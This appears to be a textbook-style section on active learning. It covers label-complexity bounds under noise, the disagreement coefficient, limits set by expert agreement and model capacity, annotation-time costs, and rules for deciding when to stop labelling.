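*Label complexity* is the number of labels a method needs to reach a given error. Let v be the lowest error that any model of the chosen type can reach, and e the error above v. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives the label complexity for finding one boundary on a line when v is zero. It is proportional to log(1/e) when the method selects which cases to label, and to 1/e when cases are chosen at random. The selection method here is the halving search from the blood-sample example.

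The exponential advantage can disappear when v is above zero. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, strengthened a result from Kääriäinen's *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (2006). They proved that, on some data, every selection rule needs a number of labels proportional to at least

d × v² / e²

where d is the VC dimension, the measure of a model's flexibility from the section on relabelling. The corresponding rate for random labels is about d × (v + e) / e². The table leaves out d and all other constants, so only the ratios within each pair of columns mean anything.

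| Excess error e | v = 0, selected | v = 0, random | v = 10%, selected (at least) | v = 10%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 100 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 0.5% | 8 | 200 | 400 | 4,200 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 101,000 |

Without noise, the saving grows from 14-fold to 100-fold as the target gets stricter. With noise at v = 10%, the saving is 11-fold for an excess error of 1% and approaches 10-fold, or 1/v, for smaller errors. At v = 25%, the limit would be about 4-fold. With noise, halving a small excess error takes about four times as many labels with or without selection, so b in the learning-curve formula is 0.5 in both cases and selection changes only a.

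This happens because the proof uses data in which most cases have an obvious label and the rest have labels that are almost random. For v = 10% and e = 1%, 76% of the cases are obvious, and among the other 24% the more likely label appears only 58% of the time. A selection rule can skip the obvious cases, but it still has to collect many labels for each kind of hard case to find out which label is more likely. Random selection already uses 24% of its labels on the hard cases, so skipping the obvious ones reduces the number of labels needed only about fourfold in this example. The elevenfold figure is larger because the formulas omit constants.

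This bound applies to the least favourable data, so a real project may do better. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), exponential savings typically occur with relatively simple models, such as linear classifiers, and favourable noise. Noise is favourable, for example, when no case has nearly even odds of receiving either label.

Another way to recover the savings is to let the model decline to answer. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) presents an algorithm that abstains only when the two possible labels are almost equally likely, and needs exponentially fewer labels than methods that must always answer. But someone still has to handle the cases it declines. In the example above, the model could decline up to 24% of all cases, so handling them once the model is in use might take up the expert time saved during training.

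In the bound, v²/e² is 1 when the excess error equals v, 4 when it is half of v and 100 when it is a tenth of v. This suggests that selection can bring rapid gains while the excess error is well above v, but much slower gains below that. Price and Zhou's guarantee likewise covers only excess errors that are at least a constant multiple of v.

### The disagreement coefficient

Many selection rules in this theory request labels only where models that are still plausible disagree. Their savings depend on how many such cases there are. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) gives the usual measure, the disagreement coefficient:

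θ(e) = the largest value, over all r > e, of (share of cases in dispute at r) / r

The share in dispute at r is the share of cases on which at least two models within r of the best model disagree. A model is within r if its predictions differ from the best model's on at most a share r of the cases.

For a single boundary on a line, the coefficient is 2. Models within 1% of the best one have boundaries at most 1% to the left or right of its boundary, so only 2% of the cases are in dispute and the rule can skip the other 98%. In the earlier search for a short stretch of diseased samples, the coefficient is about 100 if no such stretch exists. The best model then labels every sample healthy, and a model that labels any 1% stretch diseased is within 1% of it. These stretches cover the whole line, so every case is in dispute and the rule can't skip any.

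Selecting cases can still save labels when the coefficient is high. Price and Zhou describe a task with N candidate models in which the labels of a few cases together give the number of the right model in binary. With 1,024 models, ten labels would be enough. The models also disagree on 1,024 other cases that reveal much less. Rules based on the coefficient treat all the disputed cases alike, so they choose almost at random for a long time. Price and Zhou's algorithm needs at most about log(number of models) times as many labels as the best possible method.

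Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, settled a related question that had been open for about two decades. The best selection method always has a smaller main term in the number of labels than random selection, by a factor proportional to v, and that term no longer depends on the disagreement coefficient. Every type of model can therefore benefit in principle. But the main term dominates only when the excess error is small, so the result does not guarantee a large saving on a budget of a few hundred labels.

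Measured savings are smaller than the formulas suggest. Beygelzimer and colleagues tested a method that gives each case at least a 10% chance of being labeled, and a higher chance the more ten decision trees disagree about it. The method then weights the labels to correct for this selection. The table compares it with a model that had labels for all the training cases.

| Dataset | Error, all labels | Error, selected labels | Share of labels used |
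|---|---|---|---|
| spambase | 8.9% | 9.0% | 44% |
| letter | 13.0% | 13.8% | 75% |
| adult | 14.5% | 14.1% | 40% |
| pima | 26.4% | 23.3% | 68% |
| yeast | 28.6% | 28.8% | 82% |

The method saved between 18% and 60% of the labels. The three-percentage-point improvement on pima amounts to about seven of 230 test cases and could be due to chance.

A team can test whether selection changes a or b in its own project by comparing the saving at an easy target with the saving at a strict one. A similar saving at both targets suggests that selection changes a, while a larger saving at the strict target suggests that it changes b. The test requires a second learning curve from randomly chosen cases. Few teams can spare the annotation effort for this, so they usually have to make the comparison on a similar dataset that already has labels.

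### Ceilings set by experts

When experts disagree on a case, no model can match all of them. The limit on the model's performance depends on why they disagree, though teams often assume it equals the level of agreement between experts.

A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another if their disagreements come from independent slips. With two equally common classes and experts who are each right on 90% of cases, two experts agree on 82% of cases, a kappa of 0.64, while a perfect model agrees with either expert on 90%, a kappa of 0.80. If the experts are instead unanimous on 80% of cases and split evenly on the other 20%, they agree with one another on 90% of cases, and no model can agree with them more often than that on average.

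A team can test for this ceiling by having at least four experts label the same random cases. It then scores each expert against the majority of the others, and the model against the same majorities. If the model does as well as the experts, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to improve it measurably. If it does much worse, as Google's ad classifiers did, something else is limiting the gains.

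Clarifying the guidelines can raise this ceiling when adding labels cannot. Dong, Delange and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records*, trained models at a French hospital to recognise whether a sentence says that a patient has a given condition. In the second of two rounds, the two specialists' agreement on heart failure was only 57%, below the project's threshold of 0.8, because of confusion about certain concepts. The team listed the ambiguous terms, clarified them with a medical expert, and used the list to find sentences for the specialists to review. The specialists then corrected old labels under the new definitions. A vote between two people using different definitions could not have made these corrections.

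### Ceilings set by the model and the pool

The model's capacity can limit the gains long before expert disagreement does. If a perfect model would match 96% of the experts' labels but the chosen type of model cannot exceed 88%, cleaner labels can close little of the gap. In the theory above, the missing capacity is part of v.

The simplest test of whether the model's capacity limits the gains is to train a larger or better-pretrained model on the same labels. If it does clearly better while the old model no longer gains from new labels, capacity was probably the limit. For a simple model, high error on its own training cases is another sign. Low training error is weak evidence about a large network's capacity, because the network can memorise its labels.

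A better starting model can help more than a better selection rule. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026), a review of 164 studies on recognising animals in sound recordings and images and on related methods, cites a 2022 study by Tamkin and colleagues. In that study, active learning needed up to five times fewer labels with suitable pretrained models than with models that had no pretraining.

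The pool can also run out of useful cases. Dong and colleagues' specialists labelled 991 sentences in the first round and found five that reported a family history of cancer. Another 11,128 sentences in the second round contained only two. The trained model's average F1 score for this class was 0.73, compared with 0.94 for handwritten rules, though both figures are very uncertain because there were only seven positive sentences. A team can detect this limit by counting the new examples of a rare class in each batch. If the count drops to almost zero, the team needs a different source of cases, because ranking the same pool better would turn up few more.

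### Hard cases use more of the budget

Experts label fewer cases in a fixed number of hours if the selected cases take longer. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of sorting biomedical articles by relevance, where the time per article depends on its length, its complexity and the annotator. McEwen and colleagues describe the same problem in wildlife recordings. An expert can confirm a clear call in seconds, but an ambiguous one may require extensive analysis, and selection rules often pick the ambiguous ones.

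The rule in the first table needs about half as many labels as random selection, so it saves expert time only if a selected case takes less than about twice as long to label as a random one.

Experts also make more errors on hard cases. If they are right on 95% of ordinary cases but 80% of hard ones, a hard case needs a majority vote of five independent labels to be about as reliable as an ordinary case with one label. If each of those labels also takes twice as long, the hard case uses ten times as much expert time. A team can check for both problems by timing experts on a few dozen selected cases and a few dozen random ones, and having a second expert label all of them.

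Annotation effort also depends on what the expert has to do. In *Efficiently correcting machine learning*, Holmes, Frank and colleagues (2022) studied projects in which the current model labels each batch of images and the expert only corrects the errors. They compared five ways of ordering the images, on four datasets with three pretrained networks. Three methods used active learning to update the order after every batch, and the other two fixed it in advance. The active methods required more corrections than the fixed ones to reach the same accuracy, because they pick images on which the model is unsure, so more of its proposed labels are wrong.

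Suppose random selection needs 1,000 images to reach a target and the model labels 90% of them correctly, which leaves 100 corrections. A selection rule needs only 500 images, but the model gets 40% of these wrong, which leaves 200 corrections. The rule halves the number of labels and doubles the number of corrections. Which method takes less time depends on both:

Expert time = images × time to check one + corrections × extra time to correct one

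In this example, the selection rule is faster if a correction takes less than five times as long as a check. Holmes and colleagues assumed that checking takes no effort, because mislabeled images stand out when the screen groups images by predicted label. This is plausible for photos of everyday objects but would not be for medical scans, where confirming a correct label can take as long as assigning one.

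Kernel herding, one of the fixed orders, starts with the most typical image and then adds images that represent the whole pool but differ from those already chosen. It did best on the more complex datasets. On the simpler ones, no method beat random order, though Holmes and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### Paying by the question

Labels can also be divided into smaller units. An annotator choosing among 200 kinds of object may need to answer several yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it a dog?" and then "Is it a poodle?". In *Active Learning with Partial Feedback*, Hu, Lipton and colleagues (2018) measured annotation effort by counting these questions instead of finished labels. Their program chose both the image and the next question, and could move on from an image with only a partial label, such as "some kind of dog". Training on a partial label raises the total probability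 that the model gives to the classes still possible.

One test used Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. Picking images at random and choosing questions in a fixed way, it took 827,000 questions to label everything, or about eight per image. The two best methods took 491,000 and 484,000, about 41% fewer. With a budget of 250,000 questions, one of these methods also produced a model 8.1 percentage points more accurate than the random baseline.

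Uncertainty sampling with the fixed questions did no better than random selection. Choosing the questions well greatly improved the results, even when the images were chosen at random. The most accurate method favoured questions that would leave the fewest classes still possible, and these are often about images that the model finds easy. An easy image provides less information than a hard one, but it may need only one question instead of eight, a difference that is missed when each image is counted as one label.

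The answers came from existing labels, so they were always right, and every question counted as the same amount of effort. Real people would answer "Is it an animal?" more quickly and reliably than "Is it a Rhodesian ridgeback?". Accounting for these differences might change which questions are worth asking.

When labelling is very quick, selecting cases can save little time. Dong and colleagues' specialists needed 1.2 to 2.9 seconds per sentence, depending on the condition. At that speed, labelling all 12,119 sentences once takes about four to ten hours. The whole process, including preparation and training, took 8 to 30 hours per condition. Halving the number of labels would have saved two to five hours.

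Dong and colleagues considered active learning but rejected it because the most common categories had too much influence when the model was updated. The team could not correct this by giving rare categories more weight because the distribution of the samples was uncertain. Instead, it used keyword rules to find sentences likely to be relevant, which raised the share of sentences that gave a smoking status from 0.75% to 13.5%. The team still considers active learning useful when the categories are balanced or can be balanced during data collection.

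### The cheapest point to stop

More labels are worthwhile as long as they prevent errors that would cost more than the labels do. Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, express this as a total cost:

Total cost = error rate × cost per error × number of predictions + labels × cost per label

The number of predictions covers the model's whole period of use. Suppose a label costs $5, an error costs $1 and the error rate follows the random curve from the first table. For a model that will make 10,000 predictions, the total cost is lowest at about 160 labels, with an error rate of 21%. For a model that will make a million, it is lowest at about 3,400 labels, with an error rate of 8.4%. The value of c does not affect the best stopping point, because unavoidable errors add to the total cost but more labels do not prevent them.

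A team does not know its learning curve in advance, so it needs a rule for deciding when the gains have become too small to keep labeling. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues compared 13 of these stopping rules on nine datasets with three kinds of model. They stress that no rule is best for every application, because each one balances accuracy against the number of labels differently.

### Stopping when predictions are stable

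Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker proposed one such rule in 2009. The team sets aside a fixed group of cases from the pool, without labelling them, and has each of the last few models classify them. It calculates kappa for every pair of models and stops when the average reaches 0.99. With two equally common classes, a kappa of 0.99 means that two models differ on 0.5% of the cases.

The rule needs no test labels, but it only measures whether the model has stopped changing. A model can be stable while confidently misclassifying an entire group of cases. Successive models can also be similar before they have learned much, if the batches are very small or training continues from the old weights. Experts therefore still need to label a small random sample to show how well the stable model performs.

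Other rules stop annotation when the model's expected error on the pool falls below a threshold such as 1%. These rules depend on good calibration, and ambiguous cases can prevent them from ever triggering. If 10% of the cases in the pool are equally likely to belong to either of two classes, even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected error of at least 5%.

The team can also use labels it already has to decide when to stop. Before adding each new batch to the training set, it checks how often the current model's predictions match the experts' labels, and stops when they match, say, 90% of the time. The batch contains unusually hard cases, so this figure understates the model's accuracy on ordinary cases and the team may continue for too long.

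### Stopping when the validation gain is small

*From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes the common rule of stopping when the improvement on a validation set falls below a threshold. It notes that such rules assume every label takes the same effort. If later batches are harder to label, the team should divide the gain by expert hours instead of by the number of labels.

This rule can require a large validation set. On the random curve above, going from 1,600 to 1,700 labels lowers the error by only 0.15 points. If exactly one of the two models is right on 4% of the cases, a team would need about 70,000 validation labels for that gain to be twice its standard error. The team can instead measure over a longer interval. The gain from 400 to 1,600 labels is five points, and if exactly one of those two models is right on 10% of the cases, about 160 validation labels are enough. But by waiting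 longer to measure, the team may continue well past the best stopping point.

The validation labels usually come from the same experts. McEwen and colleagues therefore write the budget as a sum:

Total budget = training labels + validation labels

They add that studies almost never count validation labels toward the annotation effort, even though the labels selected for training are a poor substitute for them. Labels for randomly chosen cases can be used for both training and validation through cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set.

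Reserving labels for validation reduces the advantage of selection. With 1,600 labels, the rule in the first table reaches 8.5% error and random selection reaches 10%. If the team using the rule reserves 400 of its labels for validation, training on the other 1,200 gives 9.0% error, and the lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 1. An error rate estimated from those 400 labels would still have a standard error of about 1.4 points.

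Active testing, which selects the test cases and weights them to correct for the selection, can reduce the expert effort needed for validation. The team can stop checking cases when the margin of error is small enough.

*Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) proposes a stopping method based on total cost and tests it with a mixture of half selected and half random labels. With a realistic stopping rule, the mixture had only a very small advantage.

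### Stopping when the model agrees with experts

The third kind of rule, which Google's ad-safety team had planned to use, stops the relabeling once the model agrees with experts as closely as they agree with one another. This rule is easy to explain to the model's users.

The rule requires at least two experts to label the same cases, so a test set of 250 cases needs at least 500 labels. The target may also be wrong. In the earlier example of experts who make independent slips, the rule would end the work at a kappa of 0.64, although a perfect model could reach 0.80. If the experts share misunderstandings, they will agree closely, and a model can meet the target by learning their mistakes. If the model lacks the capacity to reach the target, the rule never ends the work, so the project needs a second stopping rule based on gain or cost.
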